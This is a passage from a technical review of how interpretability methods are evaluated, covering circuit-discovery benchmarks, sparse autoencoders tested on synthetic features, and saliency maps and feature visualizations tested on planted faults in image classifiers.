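| EAP, patching from another prompt | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Information flow routes (no interventions) | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
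| Attribution patching of neurons, with integrated gradients | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Attribution patching of neurons | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG-inputs performed best on average, with EAP-IG-activations, plain EAP and uniform gradient sampling close behind. The best method varied by task. On the harder science questions, for instance, plain EAP had the lowest distance on Llama-3.1, 0.18 compared with 0.22 for EAP-IG-inputs.

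The methods' ranking on the known circuit only loosely matches their rankings on the language models. EAP-IG-activations does well on all of them. But EAP-IG-inputs, the overall winner, ties on the known circuit with information flow routes, which is among the least faithful methods on the language models. Exact patching is the best method on GPT-2 small but the worst on the known circuit. Across the ten methods, excluding random scores, the known circuit's ranking has a rank correlation of about 0.65 with Qwen-2.5's and about zero with GPT-2 small's. The two language models' rankings have a correlation of only about 0.47 with each other, so the mismatch with GPT-2 small counts less against the planted network. All these figures are imprecise because they come from only ten methods and a single planted network.

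All the faithfulness tests in *MIB* patch with activations from another prompt. EAP does far better on these tests when it also patches from another prompt during its search. Mueller and colleagues expected this, partly because the search then resembles the test. On the known circuit, however, patching with averages did slightly better. Some of the advantage on the language models may therefore come from matching the test conditions rather than from finding the right edges.

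Exact patching's score of 0.28 is strange because it is well below chance. Mueller and colleagues point out that they ran the method on fewer examples because it is slow, and that it tests each edge separately, which can miss effects that appear only when several edges change together. But using fewer examples should push a score towards chance, not below it. Strict training is also supposed to leave the components outside the circuit with almost no effect for exact patching to detect.

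Three teams submitted eight circuit-finding methods to a later competition that used *MIB* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). Averaging the scores from several methods worked especially well, as did discarding edges whose estimated effect changes sign between samples of the data. But none of the new entries has a score on the known circuit, so the reported progress is entirely in faithfulness.

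### When the more faithful circuit is the worse one

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a circuit with a higher faithfulness score reproduces the network's behavior better than another circuit of the same size.

They used ten InterpBench networks and four tasks in pretrained language models: "Mary and John", comparing years, completing a Python function's documentation, and predicting the letters of an acronym. Each task had a reference circuit, either planted in the network or taken from published work. They created competing circuits by replacing parts of the reference circuit with the same number of parts from outside it. The replacements ranged from a single part to 75% of the circuit, with up to 30 random versions of each. They used no discovery algorithm, so only the evaluation could cause a wrong ranking.

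InterpBench specifies its circuits as lists of components, but Geng and colleagues needed lists of edges. Copying the listed edges left out some of what the components contribute, so they kept every outgoing edge of each component in the circuit, which expanded one circuit from 30 edges to 587. They excluded InterpBench's "Mary and John" network because they could not validate this conversion for it. *MIB*'s planted network follows the same design, so a faulty list of edges might also explain the strange score for exact patching.

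Geng and colleagues computed a circuit's faithfulness from the KL divergence between its predictions and the full network's on 100 prompts. They judged its quality by held-out behavior, which for most tasks meant how often it gave the same answer as the full network, right or wrong, on 100 other prompts. For the year comparison, they counted correct answers instead. A pair of circuits is misranked if the one with worse held-out behavior has the higher faithfulness.

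The quality measure always used resampling, which replaces signals with ones from other prompts, while the faithfulness score used resampling, averages or zeros. The table gives the lowest and highest misranking rates among the edited circuits.

| Replacement in the faithfulness score | Ten InterpBench tasks | Four language-model tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 0.7%–16.3% | 4.4%–7.8% |
| Averages | 1.1%–21.6% | 6.2%–24.7% |
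| Zeros | 8.4%–70.2% | 18.6%–53.4% |

At a misranking rate of 70%, a researcher would do better by always choosing the circuit that scores as less faithful. Other measures of faithfulness did not help. Across all 14 tasks, resampling misranked 3.7% of pairs when faithfulness was measured by KL divergence, and 6.1% and 5.2% when it was measured by two scores based on the margin between right and wrong answers.

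Most ranking mistakes under resampling are small. The median loss in held-out agreement is 0.5 percentage points on InterpBench and 1 point on the language models, though 1,138 of the 4,787 misranked InterpBench pairs lose at least 5 points. Zeroing can cause much larger losses. On one InterpBench task, it ranked an edited circuit above the planted one in 72% of comparisons, and the held-out agreement of those edited circuits was on average 61 points lower.

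The same problem occurs with circuits found by real discovery methods. Geng and colleagues ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and an edge-masking method 30 times on every task, trimmed the resulting circuits to the size of the reference circuit, and compared pairs found by the same method. On the language-model tasks, resampling misranked 13.2% of pairs from edge masking, 15.9% from EAP, 20.6% from ACDC and 24.4% from EAP-IG. The average loss was between 0.9 and 2 points, so choosing by score often gave the worse circuit but seldom a much worse one.

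They attribute the misranking to "context distortion". Replacing the signals outside a circuit changes the inputs to the circuit's components, so those components operate under conditions that may never arise in the intact network. One circuit can perform better than another under those conditions without describing the network's normal behavior more accurately.

To test this, they chose 100 pairs that were still misranked on new prompts. When they restored the intact network's signals on some of the edges outside the circuits, the faithfulness score ranked 96 of the pairs correctly. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of outside edges was enough.

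This is good evidence that replaced signals contribute to the wrong rankings, but it is easy to read too much into the 96. The search tried up to 50 sets of signals per pair, and only one had to succeed, provided that it also worked on the held-out prompts. Some sets restored 80% of the groups, which brings both circuits close to the full network. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the restored signals may also supply information that the circuit could not compute alone.

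The quality measure also runs each circuit with resampled signals around it, so it too is subject to context distortion. The high figures for zeros show how often zeroing and resampling give conflicting results about two circuits, and someone who trusted zeroing could attribute the conflict to resampling. On InterpBench, there is good reason to trust resampling more, because zeroing also removes the constants that outside components may contribute.

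Geng and colleagues also did not measure quality by overlap with the planted circuit, although InterpBench would have allowed it, because other circuits might reproduce the same behavior. Such circuits turned out to be common. For each of six of the ten InterpBench tasks, EAP-IG returned 30 different circuits, at most one of which could be the planted circuit. These circuits agreed with the network 100% of the time on average, while the planted circuits agreed with it between 97.8% and 100% of the time.

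### Many circuits in one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for every acceptable explanation of networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each that computes "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

They first listed every possible circuit and ran each one without the rest of the network, and 85 computed the function perfectly. For each of these 85, they looked for ways to interpret its units as logic gates that matched their activations, and found about 536 on average.

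Méloux and colleagues then started from an algorithm and looked for it in the network. A network can compute "exclusive or" in many ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Or it could check for "first but not second" and "second but not first", and accept either. They tested two candidate algorithms with interchange interventions, the same swaps that InterpBench uses in training. Both algorithms passed perfectly, in a total of 159 different placements.

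The disagreement is smaller than 85 circuits would suggest, because adding an idle connection to a working circuit produces another working circuit. Two different algorithms passing the same causal test is stronger evidence of disagreement.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to about 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow them to one. Training a network on several logic gates at once did reduce the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. This gives some hope that language models, which do many tasks, have fewer competing explanations. But Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

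Méloux and colleagues point out that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. But two incompatible explanations are a problem for anyone trying to learn which algorithm the network uses.

Language models also have many circuits for one task, but there the differences may be superficial. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran ACDC on five language models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, for example by predicting "D" after "A B C D … A B C". The researchers extracted 75 circuits using either common or rare words. The circuits had different edges, even when the search was repeated with words of similar frequency. But circuits found with rare words also worked on common ones, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by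 most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers conclude that ACDC samples from a family of interchangeable circuits.

As a control, they also trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by direct intervention that the rules used different components. Their procedure detected the difference in these networks, so it could find at least some separate mechanisms, though it could have missed very small differences or ones inside a single component.

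The usual way of testing a circuit keeps every outgoing connection of each component in it, which makes the interchangeable circuits easy to overlook. Makou and colleagues found that keeping all these connections raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the edges ACDC had selected. Geng and colleagues' planted circuits also keep them all, so the 30 perfect circuits on each of the six tasks may share the same working part and differ mainly in edges that do nothing.

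### Does planting a mechanism solve the problem?

Interchange training ensures that the planted program is a correct description of the network, but not that it is the only one. In Méloux and colleagues' network, two different algorithms passed the same swap test that this training uses. A method that returned another valid description of an InterpBench network would therefore lose points for a correct answer.

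Strict training narrows the possible explanations. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should have to give a causal reason for leaving components out. Strict training provides one, because it ensures that swapping any single component outside the circuit has almost no effect. A compiled network can narrow the explanations further, as in `frac_prevs`, where the smallest working circuit is unique.

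Planted networks show which components matter more reliably than they show which edges matter or what algorithm the components carry out. If a method leaves out a component whose swap changes the output every time, it has made a mistake. If it finds the right components but differs from the planted circuit on a few edges, it may have found another valid circuit. AUROC alone counts both as errors, but a benchmark could separate them by running the same swaps on the circuit the method returned.

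## Sparse autoencoders tested on known features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its own features, whereas a circuit finder selects from existing components such as attention heads. Testing an SAE therefore requires a list of the true features, which researchers have when they construct the activations themselves. They choose a set of feature directions, decide how often each feature is active, and add up the directions of the active features to make each synthetic activation. Then they train an SAE on these activations and check whether it finds the original directions.

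### The objective and the assumption behind it

An SAE's encoder turns a vector of activations $x$ into a much longer list of numbers $z_1, \dots, z_m$, its latents, most of which are zero. Its decoder gives each latent a direction $d_j$ and rebuilds the activations from the active ones:

$$\hat x = b + \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j d_j$$

Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\|x-\hat x\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|\Big].$$

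The first term penalizes errors in the reconstruction, and the second penalizes activity in the latents. Newer types of SAE control sparsity in other ways:

- TopK keeps the $k$ largest latents for each input and sets the rest to zero.
- BatchTopK keeps the largest latents across a batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more latents than others.
- JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent.
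- Matryoshka SAEs must also reconstruct the input from only the first few latents, which encourages them to put general concepts there.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) rest on the assumption that activations are sparse sums, $x = \sum_j a_j f_j$, with more features $f_j$ than dimensions but only a few nonzero $a_j$ at a time. If so, an ideal SAE's directions $d_j$ would match the true $f_j$, possibly in a different order, which is roughly how *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) defines full recovery. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) describes the assumption as a hypothesis and lists two kinds of evidence for it, neither of which compares the learned features with the true ones: SAEs outperformed older techniques such as principal component analysis, and their features looked meaningful to people and to language models that scored them.

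A small example shows how an SAE can reconstruct its inputs perfectly with the wrong features. Suppose a model represents "animal" as (1, 0) and "dog" as (0, 1). Every dog is an animal, so a text about a cat produces (1, 0) and a text about a dog produces (1, 1). Here are two SAEs with two latents each:

| | Directions | Latents for the cat | Latents for the dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| True features | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
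| Wrong features | (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1.41 |

Both SAEs reconstruct every input exactly, but on dogs the wrong SAE has a total activity of 1.41 instead of 2, so it has the lower loss for any positive $\lambda$. Its first latent looks like an "animal" feature but does not activate on dogs, and its second is an equal mixture of "animal" and "dog". Researchers call this pattern "feature absorption".

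An SAE can also miss rare features and still score well on explained variance, the usual measure of reconstruction. With ten perpendicular features of equal strength, two active half the time and eight active 1% of the time, an SAE that finds only the two common ones explains about 86% of the variance.

### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether an SAE that reconstructs its inputs well has found the right features. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as the true features and built each input from about 20 of them. They gave the SAEs 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active latents per input, so both settings matched the data. They scored recovery by the cosine similarity between each true feature and the closest learned direction.

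In the simpler setting, every feature was equally likely to be active. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 features. For BatchTopK, only 3 features had a similarity above 0.8. TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of the features.

TopK's success shows that the data were enough to determine the features. That isn't obvious when there are far more features than dimensions, and *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) treats it as a question to settle before claiming that any algorithm recovers them. The other three types of autoencoder missed the features even though the data determined them. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK did better because it strictly limits how many latents are active for each input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions.

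The wrong directions can explain so much variance because there are so many of them. An SAE that can pick any 20 of 3,200 directions in a 100-dimensional space can get fairly close to most vectors, even if the directions are random.

In the second setting, some features were active on about 6% of inputs and others on only about 3 in a million. All four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three types recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. This resembles the ten-feature example, since the most frequent 9% of features account for about 59% of all activity in these data.

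### Random baselines on real models

Nobody has a list of the true features of a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues used a different kind of check there. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B and compared them with versions in which they had fixed one part at random values:

- The frozen decoder has random directions, and only the encoder learns.
- The soft-frozen decoder can adjust its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
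- The frozen encoder has random weights, so training can adjust the thresholds and the decoder but not the pattern each latent responds to.

If the usual scores measure whether an SAE has learned real features, a fully trained SAE should score much higher than SAEs that are not fully trained. The table shows the results for BatchTopK on one layer of Gemma. Probing measures how well a single latent can classify texts, for instance by sentiment. Causal editing tests whether changing the latents can change the model's answer for the country Paris is in to Japan, without changing its answer that Parisians speak French.

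| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

They also ran automated interpretation, in which one language model describes a latent and another uses the description to predict which texts activate it. The predictions were 90% accurate for the fully trained SAE and 88% accurate for the soft-frozen one, compared with 50% for guessing.

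Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result slightly when they say that the baselines match trained SAEs. No single baseline does so on every measure, and their headline comparison uses the best baseline for each. Across both models, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature perpendicular to that starting point. But when Korznikov and colleagues required a similarity of at least 0.95, which lowers the possible similarity to the perpendicular feature to about 0.31, probing fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and causal editing from 0.73 to 0.68. So these scores depend only weakly on whether the directions are right. This is a good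 reason to distrust the scores, but it doesn't show that trained SAEs learn nothing. Korznikov and colleagues also present it as a criticism of the evaluations.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomized the language model instead of the SAE. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. The automated interpretation scores for the trained and random models were often similar, especially for the larger models. As a control, they fed a trained model random noise in place of each word, and the scores fell to near chance.

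The descriptions of the random models' latents may well be correct. A random network still passes on information about its input, so a latent can reliably fire at one word. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different words. In the trained models the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract features, but in the random models the latents stayed tied to one or a few words. The score measures how well a description fits a latent's responses, so a high score does not show that training produced the feature.

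### Correlation, hierarchy and superposition

In Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic data, each feature is active independently of the others, which is unlikely in a real model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a larger and more realistic set of 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. To make an activation, their generator works as follows:

1. It draws one number per feature from a correlated normal distribution, and switches on each feature whose number exceeds a threshold. The threshold determines how often the feature is active, and the correlations make some features tend to occur together.
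2. It applies a hierarchy to 10,880 of the features, which form 128 trees. A feature such as "dog" can be active only if its parent, "animal", is. Siblings such as "dog" and "bird" exclude each other, and a child is stronger when its parent is stronger.
3. It multiplies each active feature's strength by its direction and adds up the results.

The features are in superposition, and the average cosine similarity between a feature and its nearest neighbor is about 0.15. A few features are common and most are rare, like words in a language.

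Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend SAEs with only 4,096 latents, because they expect a real language model to have more features than any SAE has latents. They score recovery in two ways. For the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), they pair each latent with a different true feature, choosing the pairs that maximize total cosine similarity, and average the similarities. The F1 score treats each latent as a detector for its closest feature. It combines precision, the share of the latent's firings that are correct, with recall, the share of the feature's appearances on which the latent fires. An SAE needs to do well on both scores, because a latent can have the right direction and still fire at the wrong times.

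Of the SAE types tested, Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1, with F1 peaking at about 0.88, but their reconstruction was poor. Logistic regression classifiers, trained with the correct labels on the 4,096 most common features, reached 0.97. The labels give them a big advantage, but their score shows that the activations contain the information in a simple form.

Several of these results match what researchers had already seen on language models. In both settings, Matryoshka SAEs do well despite poor reconstruction, SAE latents do worse than ordinary classifiers, BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform about equally well, and allowing more active latents raises recall and lowers precision. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso take this as evidence that results on their data apply to real models. It is some evidence, but they knew about these patterns in advance, and quite different synthetic data might reproduce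 them too.

The benchmark also exposed a new problem with Matching Pursuit SAEs, which had the best reconstruction of any type but poor MCC and F1. An ordinary SAE computes all its latents at once, while a Matching Pursuit SAE picks them one at a time over $k$ steps. At each step, it picks the latent whose direction best fits what is left of the input, then subtracts that latent's contribution.

To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 1,536 down to 256, which makes the features overlap more. As the overlap grew, the Matching Pursuit SAEs explained more variance even though their MCC and F1 fell, while the other SAEs explained less variance. The step-by-step search in Matching Pursuit SAEs can apparently use accidental overlaps between features to reduce the remaining error without learning the features. A researcher training these SAEs on a language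 model would see only the improved reconstruction and might well mistake it for progress.

### Testing the benchmarks themselves

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) collects the standard tests that researchers use to compare SAEs on language models. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) uses synthetic data to check whether better SAEs score higher on those tests. Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five types on SynthSAEBench and added an oracle whose directions and activity exactly match those of the 4,096 most common features. The comparison also included three deliberately degraded SAEs, two with random weights and one with its decoder directions shuffled among its latents.

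Chanin made synthetic versions of three tests. Sparse probing trains a classifier on a few latents to detect a feature or a combination of features. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the latents that matter most for recognizing one class, such as a profession, and checks whether recognition of other classes suffers less. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that confuses two attributes, such as profession and gender, and measures how much of the confusion disappears when the latents for one of them are removed. Automated interpretation requires real text, and the causal editing test, RAVEL, requires a real language model, so Chanin could not check either against known features.

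Chanin also shuffled the decoder of a published SAE for Gemma-2-2B, built a random SAE with the same number of active latents, and ran the real tests on all three SAEs. The table combines results from the two experiments.

| Test | Rank correlation with MCC on synthetic data | Intact SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.49 to 0.87 | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
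| TPP, removing 10 latents | −0.03 | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| SCR, removing 10 latents | 0.65 | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Automated interpretation | cannot be tested | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Causal editing (RAVEL) | cannot be tested | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

Sparse probing passed the synthetic test, but it cannot separate good SAEs from very good ones. For single features, nearly every trained SAE scored above 99%, even though their MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A version of sparse probing that used 113 datasets instead of 5 was the most reliable test on language models, and its scores varied by about 0.2% between repeats.

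TPP failed because, at its standard setting, its scores were unrelated to MCC for the features the SAEs were supposed to learn, but had a correlation of 0.42 with MCC for rarer features the SAEs had no room for.

The perfect oracle scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, even though SCR looks acceptable in the table. When Chanin removed 500 latents instead of 10, SCR's correlation with MCC became −0.64, so better SAEs tended to get worse scores. On Gemma, both SCR and TPP scores fell during training when the tests removed 500 latents. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both metrics.

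Chanin also reports that SCR's correlation with MCC ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 when the synthetic features became more frequent or more variable in strength. Most of these variants had only five trained SAEs each, so this evidence is weaker than it appears. Sparse probing's correlation ranged from 0 to 1 across the same variants, but Chanin doesn't count that against sparse probing.

The shuffled decoder shows a limit of the tests that did well. Every direction in that SAE is attached to the wrong latent, yet sparse probing and automated interpretation gave it practically the same scores as the intact one. Both depend only on when latents fire, which is determined by the encoder, so neither can support a claim about which direction in the model represents a concept. Sparse probing can still correlate with MCC on ordinary SAEs because a good encoder and a good decoder usually develop together.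 Causal editing does detect the shuffle, but Korznikov and colleagues' soft-frozen SAE did as well on that test as the fully trained one.

### Data made from the method's own assumption

These synthetic activations are all sparse sums of fixed directions, which is the structure SAEs are designed to find. A real model may represent some concepts differently, for example as points along a curve. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) argues that each type of SAE is built on implicit assumptions about how concepts are arranged, and that its success depends on how well those assumptions fit the data. So an SAE might do well on synthetic data only because the data was designed to match its assumptions.

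Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply much as Gupta and colleagues do for InterpBench. They call the benchmark a "lower-bound test", because an SAE that fails when the assumption is true by construction is very unlikely to work on a real model. The documentation for Decode Research's *SynthSAEBench* toolkit recommends using it alongside tests on language models.

The objection is right about successes, which may not carry over from synthetic data to language models. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features in the simplest data and 43% when some features were rare. On Gemma, its frozen versions remained competitive with the fully trained one, as they did for the other types. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* describes how Claude improved SAEs on SynthSAEBench, partly by adapting an algorithm from a 2010 paper, but at the time of writing nobody had verified that the improvements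 carried over to language models.

The reply is mostly right about failures, but it holds only if the synthetic data is at least as easy as real activations in every way that matters. The synthetic data is linear, which makes it easier, but it might be harder in other ways, because nobody knows how many features a language model has, how much they overlap or how often they are active. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the overlap in their data, 0.15, is what a billion features would produce in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. By the same measure, the overlap among Korznikov and colleagues' 3,200 random directions is about 0.35, so their claim that more realistic data could only be harder is doubtful.

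Some SAEs succeed on easier data. Heap and colleagues found that standard SAEs recovered the features of a small synthetic dataset almost perfectly if they had enough latents and the right sparsity penalty. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their four types on SynthSAEBench, TopK again recovered features best, with an average similarity of up to 0.83, while the other three stayed below 0.5. But nearly all of Chanin's SAEs, which included three of the same types, had MCCs of at least 0.56 on that benchmark. The two scores are not directly comparable because they average over features differently, but the size of the failure may depend on training and scoring as well as on the type of SAE.

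SynthSAEBench is not an ideal case either, since 4,096 latents cannot represent 16,384 features separately. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this mismatch deliberately and regard the resulting mixtures of features as a problem for SAE designers to solve. That is reasonable, but some of the shortfall is therefore due to the SAEs' size.

They also conclude that the bottleneck is the SAEs and their training, not the hypothesis that features are linear. The results show that SAEs would have trouble even if the hypothesis were true, but they don't rule out that language models also violate it.

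The synthetic results are most convincing as evidence that a good score doesn't guarantee correct features. One counterexample is enough to show this, and it doesn't have to resemble a real language model. An SAE that explains 67% of the variance with only 3 of 3,200 features right is a counterexample, and so is a benchmark that ranks a perfect SAE below imperfect ones.

Researchers can also test SAEs on data that break the assumption that activations are sparse sums of feature directions. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) represents concepts as clusters of points in two dimensions, some of which overlap. A cluster has no single true direction, so the study describes each concept by the latents that are active on every example of it, and counts two concepts as merged if their descriptions are the same. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest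 building synthetic data on several rival hypotheses and seeing which makes SAEs behave as they do on language models. If clusters or curves reproduced that behavior better than sparse sums, this would be evidence against the assumption.

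## Saliency maps, visualizations and audits tested on planted faults

Researchers can usually know a network's whole circuit, or every feature in its activations, only if the system is small or artificial. They can still test interpretability methods on ordinary networks, including large language models, by planting a single known fault, such as reliance on the hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray. They train the network to have the fault, confirm that it behaves accordingly, and check whether an interpretability method helps anyone find the fault.

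The answer key for a planted fault has much less detail than a circuit. It records what the researchers trained the network to do and how it behaves as a result, but not which units produce the behavior or how. The network can also learn a different fault from the one intended. If it was trained to react to a smiley sticker, it might instead react to any yellow disc, and a tool that correctly revealed this would be scored as wrong.

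### Planted cues in photographs and X-rays

A spurious cue is something that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted one in a set of photographs by putting every bird in front of sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network trained on these photographs sorted empty backgrounds into sky and bamboo with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the cue.

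Adebayo and colleagues then compared the saliency maps from 15 methods with two versions of the right answer, on a scale where 1 means identical. The first version marks the whole background and leaves the animal blank. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 on this version, and the other two scored below 0.08. The second version weights the background by each method's own map of the same background without an animal. Every method scored at least 0.78 on this version, and the two that had scored below 0.08 on the first scored highest. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods identify the background. But the second version comes partly from the method being tested, so a high score mainly shows that the method treats the background the same way with and without an animal.

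People made only limited use of the maps. In the same study, 54 participants played quality testers at a company that sells dog-breed classifiers, and rated how likely they were to recommend each model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The median rating for a model that relied on backgrounds was 2 or 3, depending on the saliency method, compared with 3 or 4 for a sound model. Most participants noticed that the maps highlighted an unexpected part of the picture, but some recommended the model anyway. Participants firmly rejected a model trained on wrong labels, mostly because they could see that its predictions were wrong.

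Someone who inspects a real model usually doesn't know which cue to look for. The same group tested this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. The cue was a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a network as faulty only if adding the cue switched its prediction to the class associated with that cue more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it did so less than 10% of the time.

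The table shows results for two saliency methods on hand X-rays with a tag. As a rule of thumb, the researchers treat similarity of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

| What the researchers compared | Gradient | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty network's map and the tag's true position | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Normal network's map and the tag's true position | 0.56 | 0.61 |
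| Faulty and normal networks' maps, on X-rays without a tag | 0.37 | 0.75 |

Both methods highlighted the tag even in a network that did not use it, so a highlighted tag is poor evidence that a network relies on it, although guided backpropagation looks better on the first row alone. Someone who has no X-rays with the tag can see only the third row's result. Adebayo and colleagues conclude from such figures that saliency maps do not reveal an unknown cue. By their own rule of thumb, though, the gradient maps of the two networks were only weakly similar, so the fault had changed the maps. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may be effective even when the cue is unknown. Still, a measurable difference between two networks is of little use to someone who has only one of them and doesn't know what its maps should look like.

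The 2022 study also included an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Their median rating of the faulty dog classifier was 4 without any explanation and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation, so the explanations made people more doubtful but didn't lead them to reject the model. When the researchers warned participants about possible cues, only TCAV lowered the median rating to 2. TCAV measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept that the user supplies, so the user must already suspect the tag to test for it.

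### Planted triggers

Tools that synthesize images have an advantage here because they need no examples of the fault. Casper, Li and colleagues tested these tools in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) by planting 12 triggers in a classifier that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Four were stickers, four were visual styles applied to the whole picture, and four were everyday objects. For example, a smiley sticker made the network label images "bullfrog" 96% of the time, and a fork made it label them "cicada" 31% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

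The researchers blurred the edges of the stickers because the network might otherwise have learned to react to sharp edges instead of the picture on the sticker.

They first tried 16 saliency methods on images that already contained a sticker, so the user didn't have to do the hardest part of the search, which is finding such images. They compared each map with the sticker's true position, and did the same for a simple edge detector, which ignores the network. Only occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time and records how the output changes, consistently beat the edge detector. Five other methods did modestly better than it on average. The edge detector is a more demanding baseline than the random noise used in the 2020 study, because almost any map that follows the outlines of a picture would beat noise.

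The main experiment covered nine synthesis methods, two of them new. For each trigger, each method produced 100 images and kept the 10 that scored best on its own objective. For each method, 100 people saw these images and picked the trigger from eight options. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No method led people to the right answer more than half the time on average, and none worked for the style triggers. Showing the images from all nine methods together gave the best result, but not by a statistically significant margin.

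Feature visualization worked well or poorly depending on how the program represented the image while optimizing it. Of two versions that differed only in this respect, one was among the best methods when applied to the output unit for the wrong answer, such as "bullfrog", while the other showed no convincing sign of success. Visualizing internal units that contribute to the wrong answer helped less than visualizing the output unit, perhaps because the network detects a trigger through many units at once, each of which also responds to irrelevant things.

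Casper and colleagues warn that planting a fault tends to create unusually strong associations, so a real fault may be harder to find. The multiple-choice format also makes planted faults easier to identify, because someone inspecting a real network isn't given eight candidates that include the right one. But they are reluctant to dismiss a tool because it failed on 12 triggers.

### What a visualization says about a unit

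The weak results for feature visualization could mean that people misread the images or that the images lack the necessary information. Researchers can study both possibilities without planting a fault, because they can compute an artificial unit's true response to any image.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), tested whether people could predict how covering part of an image affects a unit's activation. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square covering a different part. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more. If a unit responds to dogs' eyes, for instance, covering the eyes should reduce its activation more than covering the tail. Most participants first saw nine reference images meant to show what the unit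 responds to, and a control group saw none.

| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Synthetic feature visualizations | 68% |
| Natural photographs, blurred photographs, or a mixture of natural and synthetic images | 66% to 67% |
| None | 60% |

Guessing would give 50%, so people did fairly well with no information about the unit, probably because the most prominent object is often the one that matters. The visualizations added 8 points. This experiment found no advantage for visualizations over photographs, even though visualizations are supposed to isolate the cause of a unit's response, while in photographs a dog's eyes always come with a dog's face.

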